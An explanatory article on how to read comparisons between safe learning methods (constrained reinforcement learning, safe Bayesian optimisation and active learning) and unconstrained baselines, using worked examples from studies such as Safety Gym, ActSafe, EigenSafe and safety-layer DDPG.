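# Comparing safe learning methods with baselines that have no safety guarantees: keeping or removing the safety constraint

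## Why is a comparison between a safe method and an unsafe baseline hard to read?

In safe learning, a learner improves by trial and error but must avoid some outcomes during training, after it, or both. A robot arm may try hundreds of controller settings to find a fast one, but it must not swing into the bench. A doctor may try many settings of a spinal cord stimulator, but none that hurts the patient. This requirement is the safety constraint, and a step, query or episode that breaks it is a violation. Researchers usually compare a new safe learning method with an existing method, the baseline, to find out whether the new one is better.

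Many unsafe baselines come from ordinary machine learning and optimize only performance, so they solve a different problem from the safe method. A gap between the two methods' scores reflects both how well each one learns and how much the safety constraint lowers performance, and the scores alone don't separate these effects.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Its rule for choosing actions is a policy, written π, and training adjusts π to raise the expected return, which is the total reward over an episode. Constrained reinforcement learning adds another number at each step, the cost, which counts unsafe events: 1 if the robot has just hit something fragile, say, and 0 otherwise. The problem becomes

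maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the expected return, C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the cost limit, a number that the designer picks. The technical name for an environment with this extra signal is a constrained Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the prevalent formalism in the field.

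The limit applies to an average, which makes it weaker than the word "safe" suggests. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, an agent can do something unsafe on 25 steps of every episode and still satisfy the constraint. Some applications need the constraint to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware.

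The case for making this formulation the standard dates from 2019, when Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI that report reward and cost separately. They argued against folding safety into the reward as a fixed penalty. A designer who does that has to guess the size of the penalty before training, because no formula converts a limit such as "at most 25 unsafe steps per episode" into the right penalty. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is so small that such behaviour still earns more reward, and it may learn nothing if the penalty is too large. Even a penalty that makes the final policy safe does nothing to keep the agent within its limits during training.

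They also pointed out that safety requirements tend to saturate, meaning that past some point, reducing the hazard further does not make the system meaningfully safer. A cost limit marks that point, but a weighted sum of reward and cost has no natural way to specify it.

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that the agent will be unsafe if that function is wrong. They argue that constraints just move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. Ray and colleagues answered that researchers can learn cost functions from human data with the same techniques they use for reward functions. They also conjectured that prohibitions would transfer between tasks better than goals do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, but they did not test this experimentally.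 Keeping return and cost separate is useful even if the conjecture fails, because it lets a reader see when a method has achieved its return through unsafe behaviour.

Many algorithms for the constrained problem use an adjustable penalty. They train on reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Researchers call these Lagrangian methods. PPO-Lagrangian, for instance, is the widely used algorithm PPO with such a penalty added. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret a high final λ to mean that the agent is giving up a lot of reward to reduce cost.

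### Safe Bayesian optimisation and safe active learning

The other main type of problem has no episodes. An engineer can adjust a machine's settings x and wants to learn about an unknown function f(x), such as the machine's efficiency, but each measurement is expensive. The engineer can use Bayesian optimisation to find the setting with the highest f in few measurements, or active learning to build an accurate model of f over the whole range. Both methods usually rely on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty for every untried setting. They then choose the next setting to measure, called a query, with an acquisition function, a rule that scores possible queries by how useful their results should be.

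The safe versions add a safety measurement z(x), and a reading below zero is a violation. Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, write the conventional rule for safe active learning as a constrained search, and safe Bayesian optimisation restricts its queries in much the same way:

choose the x that maximises a(x) subject to P(z(x) ≥ 0, given the data so far) ≥ 1 − γ.

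Here a is the acquisition function and γ is the tolerance, for example 0.05. The learner picks the most useful query from the safe set, which contains the settings whose probability of being safe is at least 1 − γ.

Suppose the model predicts a safety reading of 2 at some setting, with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of a reading above zero is then about 98%, so the setting passes at a tolerance of 0.05, which requires at least 95%. If another setting has the same prediction but a standard deviation of 2, the probability is only about 84%, and the learner is not allowed to try it. Measurements close to that setting would reduce the uncertainty and might bring it into the safe set later. This is why the safe set typically starts small and grows outwards from the data.

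To create a constraint-off version of the method here, a researcher deletes everything after "subject to" and optimizes the acquisition function over all settings. In reinforcement learning, the researcher drops the cost limit and trains on reward alone.

### The price of safety

The policies that meet the safety constraint are a subset of all the policies an agent could follow. So on any task, the best policy that meets the constraint can never outperform the best policy overall. The same is true when choosing settings for a machine.

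The performance that a method gives up because it respects the constraint is the price of safety. At the optimum it can be zero, if the best policy overall happens to be safe, and in that case the task is no test of safe learning. Ray and colleagues ran unconstrained baselines on Safety Gym to rule this out. They set the scores of unconstrained PPO to 1 and averaged over all 18 environments that contain hazards. PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 0.24, and its cost above the limit was 2.6% of PPO's. In the nine environments with fewer hazards its return was 0.35, and in the nine with dense hazards it was 0.13. The same algorithm thus lost far more where there was more to avoid, so a price of safety measured in one environment is a poor guide to the price in another. (These are figures from 2019, from hand-tuned algorithms with three random seeds each. They illustrate the trade-off and say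 little about what current methods lose.)

Four years later, the trade-off looked milder on some tasks. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. They reported that in tasks with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost than PPO but earned 45% less reward.

Their results also include cases that seem to contradict the argument above. In a task where a simple robot pushes a box to a goal, the constrained algorithm RCPO earned 5.3 times the reward of unconstrained PPO while staying under the cost limit. PPO's cost was 2.3 times the limit. The argument still holds because it concerns the best policy in each group, and training does not always find the best policy. PPO evidently ended up far below it. An unconstrained baseline's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a safe method can score, and the gap between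 the two does not cleanly measure how much reward is lost by requiring safety.

Safety Gym shows how much the choice of baseline can change the apparent effect of a safety constraint. On the tasks with the simplest robot, a constrained algorithm called CPO earned a return of 1.005 on a scale where PPO is 1, so compared with PPO, CPO seems to have lost no return to its constraint. But CPO is a constrained form of TRPO, and unconstrained TRPO earned 1.436 on the same tasks. CPO's return was 30% lower than TRPO's, and it still did not fully meet the cost limit.

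### What a cautious learner cannot reach

A learner that must stay inside its safe set while it explores may also be unable to reach the best safe setting.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) describe the mechanism in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The engineer supplies a few settings already known to be safe, called the seed set, and a bound on how fast safety can change from one setting to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety margin at setting 10 is 3 and can fall by at most 1 per unit. Every setting from 7 to 13 must then be safe. The learner measures a margin of 1 at 13, so it can extend the safe set to 14. There it measures a margin of 0 and can go no further. If the machine overheats between 14 and 20 but runs safely, and best of all, at 25, the learner will never find that out, because it can only expand step by step from settings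 it already knows to be safe, and those steps can't cross the gap.

For this reason, Sui and colleagues define success as finding the best setting in the reachable set, which contains the settings that a chain of safe steps from the seed can reach. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, likewise prove optimality only over the reachable settings, since a learner that explores only its safe set cannot guarantee more. In practice, the restriction also slows learning. Li (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, notes that a learner is confident about safety mainly near the data it has already collected, and proposes bringing in knowledge from elsewhere so that it can explore safe regions not connected to its own seed. Two safe methods with different seeds or different prior data may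 therefore be searching for different optima.

This affects any result stated as regret, which is the gap between the result obtained and the best result available under a stated standard. Suppose the best setting overall scores 50, the best safe one 44 and the best reachable one 37, and the learner finishes at 36. Its regret is then 14, 8 or 1, respectively. A proof that regret shrinks towards zero may apply only to the most lenient standard, the best reachable setting, while an unconstrained baseline can search for the setting that scores 50.

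Besides gaps in the safe region, a safe learner faces the obstacle of not knowing which machine it is running, so one strategy has to be safe for every machine that is plausible at the start. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) compares the learner with a safe oracle, an imaginary controller that obeys the safety constraint but already knows which machine it is running. In the paper's simplest example, a controller chooses a power level in each of T rounds and earns a reward equal to that level. A healthy machine can run at full power forever, but a worn one uses up a fixed heat budget at a rate that grows with the square of the power.

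In an example with invented numbers, full power is 1, there are T = 10,000 rounds, and the squared power levels on a worn machine may add up to at most 100. The best plan that is safe on both machines runs at a power of 0.1 throughout and earns 1,000. On a healthy machine the oracle earns 10,000. To do better than the cautious plan, the learner needs evidence that its machine is healthy, but it can only get evidence by applying power, which uses up the budget a worn machine would need. Saligrama proves that the budget limits this evidence to a fixed amount however long the run lasts, while the evidence needed to keep the risk of a violation suitably low (1/T² in the example) grows with the logarithm of T. Waiting therefore does not help, and regret grows in proportion to T. The outcome depends on the system, though. In a braking example, braking hard is both safe and informative, and the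 controller can repeat it, so regret grows only about as fast as the square root of T.

A safe learner can therefore perform worse than an unconstrained baseline for two reasons. The constraint may limit the performance of even a controller that knows everything, and having to learn under the constraint may reduce performance further.

### Four scores, three verdicts

The following table is invented. Higher scores are better, and "with the constraint" means the method must respect the same safety constraint in both rows.

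| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 100 | 80 |
| Baseline | 90 | 78 |

In a constraint-kept design, the researchers keep the constraint on the new method and run the baseline unchanged, and the new method would lose by 10 (80 against 90). In a constraint-off design, they remove the constraint from the new method and still leave the baseline unchanged, and the new method would win by 10 (100 against 90). In an equal-constraint design, they keep the constraint on the new method and give the baseline a way to respect it too, making it a constrained baseline, and the new method would win by 2 (80 against 78).

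All three verdicts are correct. They differ because the constraint lowers the new method's score by 20 points and the baseline's by 12. With no constraint on either method, the new method learns better and leads by 10 points. Constraining only the new method turns that lead into a 10-point deficit. When both are constrained, the new method loses 8 points more than the baseline, so its lead shrinks from 10 to 2. Comparing the new method with and without the constraint isolates the 20-point drop but leaves out the baseline.

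Papers rarely fill in all four cells, and the missing ones can change the conclusion. If the new method had scored 85 without the constraint and the baseline 83 with it, a constraint-kept study would still report 80 against 90, but the new method would now be worse under every design, by 10, 5 and 3 points. A reader who sees only the 80 and the 90 cannot tell whether the new method is a strong learner whose score the constraint greatly reduces or a weak learner.

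The table also leaves out how often each method broke the constraint. If the constrained baseline exceeded its limit in one run out of ten and the new method in none, 80 against 78 understates the new method's advantage. If the reverse is true, the new method's 2-point lead may come from taking more risk. How to weigh performance against violations is a separate question.

### What a paper may be claiming

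"Our method outperforms the baseline" can stand for three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A claim that the new method is better may mean that it finds better policies or settings. The constraint-off design tests this directly. A win in the constraint-kept design also supports the claim, since the new method won despite a restriction that the baseline did not have. A loss there shows little, because the restriction may have caused it.

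A claim that a safe method outperforms an unsafe baseline may mean that it leads to fewer safety violations. Almost any working constraint will achieve this against an unconstrained baseline, and so will a robot that never moves. The claim is more informative when the baseline was also designed to be safe, or when the paper reports how much performance was lost in reducing violations.

Or it may mean better performance at equal safety, which is usually what matters to an engineer choosing between two safe methods. Establishing this requires an equal-constraint design and measurements confirming that both methods were about equally safe.

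A single paper can support different ones of these claims on different tasks. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that learns from expert demonstrations without being given the constraint. In one task, SafeQIL kept 46% of the unconstrained baseline's reward, while two other safety-minded methods kept 14% and 20% at similar safety levels, which supports the claim of better performance at equal safety. In another task, it cut cost by 76%, 30 percentage points more than one of those two methods, but its reward fell slightly below zero. This result supports only the claim of fewer violations, because an agent with negative reward is accomplishing little of the task.

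*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with a cost limit of 20, its method, PLS, was the only one in the study to satisfy the constraint in every task and earned the highest return in most of them. Where PLS earned more than a rival, the rival had either also stayed within the limit or taken more risk by exceeding it. The tasks in which a rival earned more need checking one by one, because a rival that stayed within the limit was better there, while one that exceeded it may have earned more because it wasn't held to the limit.

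## What does the comparison show if the new method keeps its safety constraint?

The most common design keeps the new method's safety constraint, and papers that use it usually report both violations and performance. The violation counts are less informative than the performance results, since almost any working constraint will lead to fewer violations than an unconstrained baseline.

The performance scores are more useful, because the gap between them gives a rough first estimate of how much the safety constraint reduces performance. The estimate is rough because training can fall well short of the best policy, as PPO's did in the box-pushing task, and because the rules of the task can raise or lower the baseline's score for reasons unrelated to learning.

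### Finding out what made the method safe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with an unconstrained baseline and with a weakened version of the method. ActSafe learns a model of how its environment responds to actions and uses the model to plan. It first explores where the model is most uncertain, as long as the expected cost stays within the safety limit, and only later optimizes for reward. It estimates a plan's cost pessimistically, by simulating several outcomes that are plausible under the model and taking the highest cost.

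The simplest tests used a pendulum and a cart with a pole hinged to it. Each algorithm had ten episodes to explore, then used what it had learned to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright. The pendulum incurred a safety cost whenever its angular speed exceeded 6, with a limit of zero. The cart incurred a safety cost whenever it strayed more than 0.5 from the centre of its track, with a limit of 0.75.

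The unconstrained baseline was OPAX, an earlier algorithm that also explores where its model is uncertain but has no safety constraint. The weakened version of ActSafe kept the cost limit but dropped the pessimism, so it evaluated each plan by the model's average prediction. As and colleagues report that ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring and that the other two were unsafe. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward than either.

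OPAX's violations are unsurprising, but they show that unrestricted exploration of these systems leads to unsafe states, so the tasks do test safety. Because OPAX lacks both the cost limit and the pessimism, comparing it with ActSafe can't show which part of ActSafe prevents violations.

The version without pessimism keeps the cost limit, so it separates the effect of the limit from the effect of pessimism. In an invented example, a plan has a predicted top speed of 5.5, and the simulated outcomes range from 4.8 to 6.4. A planner that uses the average accepts this plan, but ActSafe rejects it because the pendulum exceeds the limit of 6 in one plausible outcome. Early in learning, the model is poor and the range is wide, so many plans that look safe on average turn out not to be. The version without pessimism still broke its cost limit, so the limit alone was not enough to keep these systems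 safe.

The same comparison helps to explain ActSafe's lower reward. With OPAX as the only baseline, this deficit could have come from any difference between the two algorithms. But the version of ActSafe without pessimism also earned more than the full version, which supports As and colleagues' view that pessimism lowered ActSafe's reward. The comparison doesn't measure how much the cost limit itself lowered reward, though, because both versions were subject to it.

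In another experiment they trained a simulated robot for 300,000 steps, then changed the strength of its motors or the damping of the floor to imitate a move from a simulator to the real world. ActSafe did not always stay safe through the change when they removed both pessimism and the optimiser designed to keep every intermediate policy within the safety constraint. Pessimism also sometimes reduced performance after the change. So the trade-off they saw with the pendulum is not limited to very small problems.

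### How the reward function affects the reference score

An unconstrained baseline's score depends on what the researchers put into the reward. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, offer a recent example. Their method estimates how quickly a policy's chance of having stayed safe shrinks as an episode goes on. For large t, this chance is approximately

P(still safe after t steps) ≈ c · φ(x) · γᵗ,

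where x is the starting state, φ(x) is higher for safer starting states, c is a constant, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the policy as a whole. Leaving c and φ aside, a policy with γ = 0.999 has about a 67% chance of lasting 400 steps without a failure, and one with γ = 0.9999 has about a 96% chance. EigenSafe trains a policy to earn reward while keeping γ above a target very close to 1.

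Jang and colleagues tested EigenSafe on four simulated tasks. A two-legged runner had to keep its body low, a one-legged hopper had to keep its body high, a four-legged robot had to carry a ball without dropping it, and a lunar lander had to stay slow, upright and within bounds. They compared it with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no safety constraint, and with two constrained algorithms, RESPO and EFPPO. For each method, they plotted the number of steps before the first failure against the total reward for the episode, counting the reward whether or not the agent had failed. EigenSafe had the best balance of the two in all four tasks.

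Jang and colleagues also removed the reward terms that encourage careful behaviour in the standard versions of these tasks, such as a bonus for staying up or a penalty for a fast or tilted descent. They expressed safety only through the constraint. This makes SAC's reward a cleaner reference, because it now measures only progress on the task. But it also makes SAC's violations less meaningful, because SAC no longer had the incentive to land gently that the standard lander reward provides.

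The cap on reward probably also makes the safety constraint appear to reduce reward less than it otherwise would. In the three running tasks, the reward per step cannot exceed 1, a limit that the researchers describe as a way to keep training stable at high speeds. The two-legged runner reaches this cap at a speed of 0.5, and going faster earns nothing more. A reckless policy can therefore gain less over a careful one than it could if all extra speed were rewarded. The cap does help the reader by setting a maximum score that doesn't depend on how well SAC learned. An episode in this task lasts at most 200 steps, so no policy can score above 200.

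Jang and colleagues attribute their result to a more accurate assessment of safety. A comparison with plain SAC can't test this explanation, because SAC doesn't assess safety. The evidence must come from comparisons with RESPO and EFPPO, which also estimate safety and act on the estimate.

### When breaking the constraint pays

If the baseline earns more reward than the safe method, the safe method may be a weaker learner, or the baseline may be collecting reward that an agent can get only by breaking the constraint.

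Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, chose the second reading. Their method, SSAC, uses a danger score that rises before a collision happens, for instance when a robot is close to an obstacle and approaching it fast. Writing the score as φ (unrelated to the φ above), they require that every step satisfy

φ(next state) ≤ max(φ(current state) − η, 0),

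where η is a small positive number. If the score is well above zero, the next action must reduce it by at least η. If it is already at or below zero, the next action must keep it there.

Ma and colleagues tested SSAC in four Safety Gym environments where a simple robot drives to a goal. Some obstacles are solid pillars, while others, called hazards, are areas the robot can drive through but incurs a cost for entering. SSAC's final policies had no violations but earned less reward than some baselines. They call this reasonable because some baselines earned higher rewards by crossing the hazards instead of driving around them.

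These baselines included CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, all with a cost limit of zero. None of these three met the limit, so they could earn the reward it was meant to rule out, just as an algorithm with no limit could.

To illustrate the possible size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the direct route to a goal crosses a hazard and takes 100 steps, the detour takes 125, and a new goal appears each time the robot reaches one. In a 1,000-step episode, a robot that takes the direct route reaches ten goals and a robot that takes the detour reaches eight. The reward is about 20% lower for the robot that takes the detour, even if both have learned their routes perfectly.

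Another of Ma and colleagues' results gives their explanation some support. They included an algorithm called PPO-ISSA, which leaves the policy alone and uses a separate monitor to correct dangerous actions. It learned more slowly than SSAC but reached a comparable reward. If detours around hazards cause the lower reward, two quite different ways of avoiding hazards should earn about the same reward, as these did. This isn't proof, since both algorithms could have been mediocre learners. Making the hazards solid would test the explanation more directly, because no algorithm could then take a shortcut through them, and any remaining gap in reward would need another explanation.

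In the second set of experiments, a simulated car turned left across traffic, with no noticeable loss of reward. The car was rewarded for following a planned path at the right speed, so it had less to gain from driving dangerously. Dangerous driving was still possible, and in one example a car trained with CPO failed to wait for an oncoming vehicle and hit it.

### When a violation ends the episode

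In some experiments, the baseline loses most of its reward because it breaks the constraint. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) added a safety layer to DDPG, an unconstrained reinforcement learning algorithm. The layer checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that looks unsafe with the closest one that looks safe.

To do this it needs a prediction of how an action will change the quantity that has to stay below a limit C. Dalal and colleagues used a linear one:

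next value ≈ current value + g · a,

where a is the action and g, which a small neural network supplies for each state, is the sensitivity of the quantity to the action. Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and g is 0.1. If the policy proposes a velocity of 1, the predicted position is 0.95, which is too far. The layer reduces the velocity to 0.5, so that the ball should arrive exactly at the limit. If the policy had proposed 0.3, the layer would have left it alone. (The numbers are invented.) With several dimensions the calculation is a short formula, provided that no more than one limit matters at a time.

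Dalal and colleagues compared plain DDPG with DDPG plus a safety layer on four tasks. In two tasks, a ball had to follow a moving target without leaving a box, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. With the layer, they counted no violations in any of ten training runs on each task. DDPG also learned much faster with the layer, and plain DDPG never learned a reasonable policy in the spaceship tasks.

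Here the safety constraint seems not to have reduced the learner's performance and even to have improved it. Dalal and colleagues explain this by noting that every episode ended at the first violation. In the spaceship tasks, this rule makes safety a performance advantage.

The spaceship earns 1,000 points for reaching the target and nothing before that, so it has no reward to learn from until it first gets there. Early in training its actions are close to random, and it can reach the target only by luck. Without the safety layer, it often hits a wall first, which ends the episode before it can explore further, and it starts again away from the target. With the layer, which corrects these random actions near the walls, the ship keeps moving until it reaches the target or runs out of time.

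As an invented example, suppose a random policy has a 2% chance per step of hitting a wall and needs about 100 steps to get near the target. Only about 13% of its episodes last that long. If one in twenty of those reaches the target, the unprotected learner gets its first reward after about 150 episodes on average. The protected learner, whose episodes always last 100 steps, gets its first after about 20. It can then practise a route that leads to reward while the unprotected learner is still crashing. This difference could arise even if both learn equally well from the same amount of experience.

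In the ball tasks, leaving the box also lowers the score by ending the episode early. The ball earns reward continuously for being near its target, for up to 30 seconds. If it leaves the box after 10 seconds, it loses whatever it would have earned in the remaining 20, even if it followed the target well until then.

The result is still valid. Dalal and colleagues chose the termination rule to match industrial practice, where a cautious backup controller takes over as soon as, say, a data centre gets too hot. A learner that triggers the backup there loses time and experience. But the advantage comes from the layer and the rule together. If the episode continued after a violation and the violation were only added to a cost count, as in Safety Gym, plain DDPG would have far more chances to find the target, and the layer's lead might shrink or disappear. Running the baseline under both rules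 would show how much of the lead depends on termination.

The safety layer also had information that plain DDPG lacked. Before the main training, the researchers fitted its prediction model to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and the reported count of zero violations excludes any in those episodes. As and colleagues handled a similar problem more evenly in their experiments with camera images, giving all the methods they compared a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which safety did not matter.

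### When the constraint points towards the reward

A constraint can help a learner even without ending any episodes. As and colleagues tested ActSafe and OPAX on a harder version of the cart and pole task, where the agent earns a reward only when the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre. After one million steps of exploration, ActSafe had learned the task, but OPAX had not explored enough. OPAX succeeded after 1.25 million steps, though it broke the constraint in both cases.

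They explain that ActSafe came across rewarding states sooner because it had a smaller space to explore. This is especially likely in this task because the constraint requires the cart to stay within a certain distance of the centre, where the reward is. ActSafe therefore searched near the reward, while OPAX spent part of its exploration on positions that could never earn any. A constraint that kept the cart away from the rewarding region would have had the opposite effect.

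The result also depends on when the researchers stop. At one million steps, ActSafe looks like the better learner. With 250,000 more steps of exploration, OPAX also finds an optimal policy, and the remaining difference is in safety. Those extra steps matter for a robot that wears out or a machine that is expensive to run, but they reflect a difference in learning speed, not in the quality of the policy each method eventually finds.

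### Is an unconstrained baseline a straw man?

One may object that the comparison is unfair because plain SAC and OPAX were not designed to be safe. Someone who needs a safe controller would not consider them, so committing fewer violations than they do doesn't show that the new method is better than any realistic alternative.

The objection is right about violations, but an unconstrained baseline is still a legitimate reference point. Ray and colleagues used PPO this way on Safety Gym. A baseline's score also helps a reader judge whether a safe method's modest reward is close to what any method could achieve. The baseline becomes a straw man when it is the only method compared with the new one and the paper claims that the new method is a better way to be safe.

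In a test by As and colleagues, a humanoid robot had to walk through a field of poles, with a cost of 1 for each pole it hit and for falling over. ActSafe had far fewer violations than OPAX and a competitive reward. This is good evidence that ActSafe works on a complicated robot and that safety did not reduce the reward much in this task. Because the test compared ActSafe only with OPAX, it doesn't show whether another safe method would have done as well.

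Researchers should at least add to the baseline the remedy an engineer would try first, a penalty subtracted from the reward for coming close to danger. Dalal and colleagues gave DDPG a penalty near the walls, tried six widths for the penalty zone, and kept the best one for each task. The penalty improved the results in the ball tasks but left many violations, and in the spaceship tasks it led to very negative returns.

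That last result is weaker evidence against the baseline than it seems. The spaceship's own reward is never below zero, so the negative returns must include the penalties, and they don't show how often the ship reached its target. The 1,000-point penalty was also harsh, since a single step too close to a wall cancelled everything the ship could earn by reaching its target. The researchers varied the width of the penalty zone but not the size of the penalty, and a smaller penalty might have made the baseline more competitive.

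## What does it show if the constraint is removed from the new method?

Researchers remove the safety constraint from their own method to find out how well its learning rule works without it. The method can then query any setting or try any action, as an unconstrained baseline can, which makes the comparison even. The constraint cannot explain a win or a loss in this comparison. ActSafe's head start on the cart and pole task, by contrast, probably came from its constraint.

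Researchers can remove a constraint in several ways, but some of these also change other parts of the method.

### Three ways to remove a constraint

Researchers can switch the constraint off at test time. With Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, for example, this would mean sending the trained policy's actions to the spaceship uncorrected. Because the layer corrected its actions during training, the policy may never have learned to steer away from a wall. Its score without the layer could be much worse than the score of a policy trained without one.

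Researchers can instead retrain the method without the constraint. This is the fairer test of the learning rule because the learner can adapt to the constraint's absence. But retraining produces a new policy that has learned from different experience, and researchers often change other things at the same time.

Researchers can also loosen the constraint instead of removing it, by raising a tolerance or lowering the weight on safety. In the usual rule for safe active learning, every setting qualifies at a tolerance of γ = 1, which is the same as deleting the constraint. Testing lower values shows how performance changes as the constraint loosens. A penalty weight is harder to interpret. Halving it doesn't double the allowed safety cost, and any weight above zero still makes the learner give up some reward.

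These distinctions matter a great deal for a method that trains a neural network to make its decisions, but hardly at all for a conventional safe active learner. The conventional learner has no policy to train in advance and computes each new query from the data, so removing the constraint leaves the rest of its query rule unchanged.

### A policy retrained without safety

*Amortized Safe Active Learning* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2025), the source of the query rule above, trains such a network. A conventional safe active learner refits its Gaussian processes after every measurement and then searches for the best safe query, which is too slow for some machines. The new method instead trains a network in advance on simulated functions drawn from Gaussian processes. On a real task, the network computes the next query directly from the measurements so far. "Amortized" means that the heavy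 computation happens once, before anyone uses the method.

In simplified form, the safe network learns to choose queries with a high value of

−log p(y) − log max(γ, P(unsafe)).

Here p(y) is the model's probability density at the measured result, so −log p(y) is high for queries whose results are hard to predict from the other data. The safety term rises as the probability of a violation falls, but stops rising once that probability drops below γ.

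The researchers removed the constraint by training a separate network. It has no input for safety measurements, its simulated training tasks contain no safety function, and it has a different exploration objective. Setting γ to 1 would have been an easy way to remove the constraint, because it would turn the safety term into log 1, which is zero, and leave only the exploration term.

Li, Toussaint and colleagues changed the unconstrained network's objective because −log p(y) alone tends to push queries to the border of the input range. Results there are hard to predict because the border is far from most other measurements, but some of the information they provide is about settings outside the range. The changed objective therefore rewards a result less if it would stay unpredictable even after a dense grid of measurements across the range. They found that networks trained without this correction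 got stuck at the border far more often.

The safe network doesn't have the correction. It probably needs it less, because its simulated tasks tend to be safe in the centre and unsafe towards the border, so the safety term already draws queries inwards. Using the correction only in the constraint-off version is sensible engineering, but it means the two networks differ in more than the constraint, and a good result for the constraint-off version partly reflects the correction.

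They compared the unconstrained network with two other methods in which a pretrained network chooses the queries. Deep adaptive design (DAD, 2021) cannot handle a safety constraint. ALINE (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is meant for situations where a user needs to collect new data and draw conclusions from it instantly. The other baselines included conventional active learning with a Gaussian process, versions of it that use a different Gaussian process model or a pretrained prediction network, and random queries.

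The tasks included a sine curve, airline passenger numbers, a standard test function called Branin, and the lift of a NASA glide-back booster at different speeds and angles. After each run, the researchers measured the model's error on test points it had not been trained on. For all of these tasks except the sine curve, they scaled the outputs so that always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

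With one starting measurement and 30 queries, the new method's error on Branin was 0.21, compared with 0.99 for DAD, 0.28 for random queries and 0.19 for the Gaussian process. On the booster data, the error was 0.17 for both the new method and the Gaussian process, 0.21 for random queries and 0.48 for DAD. On the airline data, with 20 queries, the error was 0.41 for the new method and 0.42 for random queries, so selecting queries carefully made almost no difference. On a task with five inputs, based on the noise of an aircraft wing section, the error was 0.62 for both the new method and the Gaussian process and 0.79 for random queries.

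The wide lead over DAD is only weak evidence that the new method learns well. DAD is designed for functions whose formula is known apart from a few parameters, and these tasks don't provide one. DAD's error of 0.99 on Branin suggests that it was the wrong tool for that task.

ALINE was a harder opponent. In an appendix to the version that Li and colleagues published at the AISTATS conference in 2026, they report errors after fewer queries:

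| Task | Queries | New method, constraint off | ALINE | DAD | Gaussian process | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve | 10 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Airline passengers | 10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Branin | 20 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Booster | 20 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

ALINE had the lower error on three of the four tasks, although only its lead on the booster data is large compared with the standard errors. The new method also did worse than random queries on the sine curve and the booster data, although it beat them on both with the larger number of queries (on the sine curve, its error was 0.14 against 0.33 after 20 queries). The result of a comparison without the constraint can therefore depend on when the researchers stop, as it did for ActSafe and OPAX.

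The new method's clearest advantage is speed, as it ran at least ten times faster than the methods based on Gaussian processes. The researchers also calculated how many tasks a user would have to run, at five runs each, before the time saved over conventional active learning made up for the time spent on training. With two inputs, this took about 10 to 12 tasks for the new method, 18 to 21 for DAD and around 300 for ALINE. The results without the constraint therefore support the claim that the new method is about as accurate as a Gaussian process and needs much less computation.

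### The safe network against safe baselines

For the safe network, Li, Toussaint and colleagues used different baselines. Several were conventional safe active learners using an ordinary Gaussian process, a variant of one, or a pretrained prediction network. Others picked queries at random from the settings that a Gaussian process classified as safe. All the baselines used a tolerance of 0.05.

Two of the five tasks were test functions with two inputs, Simionescu and Townsend. The third used the booster data again and required a measure of the craft's pitching to stay at or above zero, which about 60% of the settings satisfied. The fourth used engine measurements with a limit on exhaust temperature, and the fifth used a simulated high-pressure fluid system with seven inputs and a limit on pressure.

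On every task, more than 95% of the safe network's queries were safe. Its errors were similar to those of the conventional safe learners, though slightly higher on Townsend, and lower than those of the safe random baselines. A run of 30 queries can include one violation and still be more than 95% safe, so whether that rate is good enough depends on what a violation does to the machine.

This comparison leaves out DAD and ALINE, so it provides no evidence about them. The baselines tested in both ordinary and safe forms include the Gaussian process methods, the learners with a pretrained prediction network, and random selection. The new method roughly matched the Gaussian process in both settings, which is mild evidence that adding a safety constraint doesn't change how the two compare.

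The researchers also ran the booster experiment with and without the constraint, but the difference between the two errors doesn't isolate its effect, because the runs differed in other ways. The safe runs began with five measurements from the safe centre of the range, while the unconstrained runs began with one. The researchers tested the safe runs only on safe points, and it is easier to predict accurately over 60% of the range than over all of it. The two networks also had different exploration objectives. The safe error could therefore be lower even if the constraint didn't help.

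### Changing the tolerance

Li, Toussaint and colleagues also trained the safe network with a tolerance of 0 instead of 0.05 and tested it on the tasks with two inputs. Its queries became safer, but the data it collected produced less accurate models.

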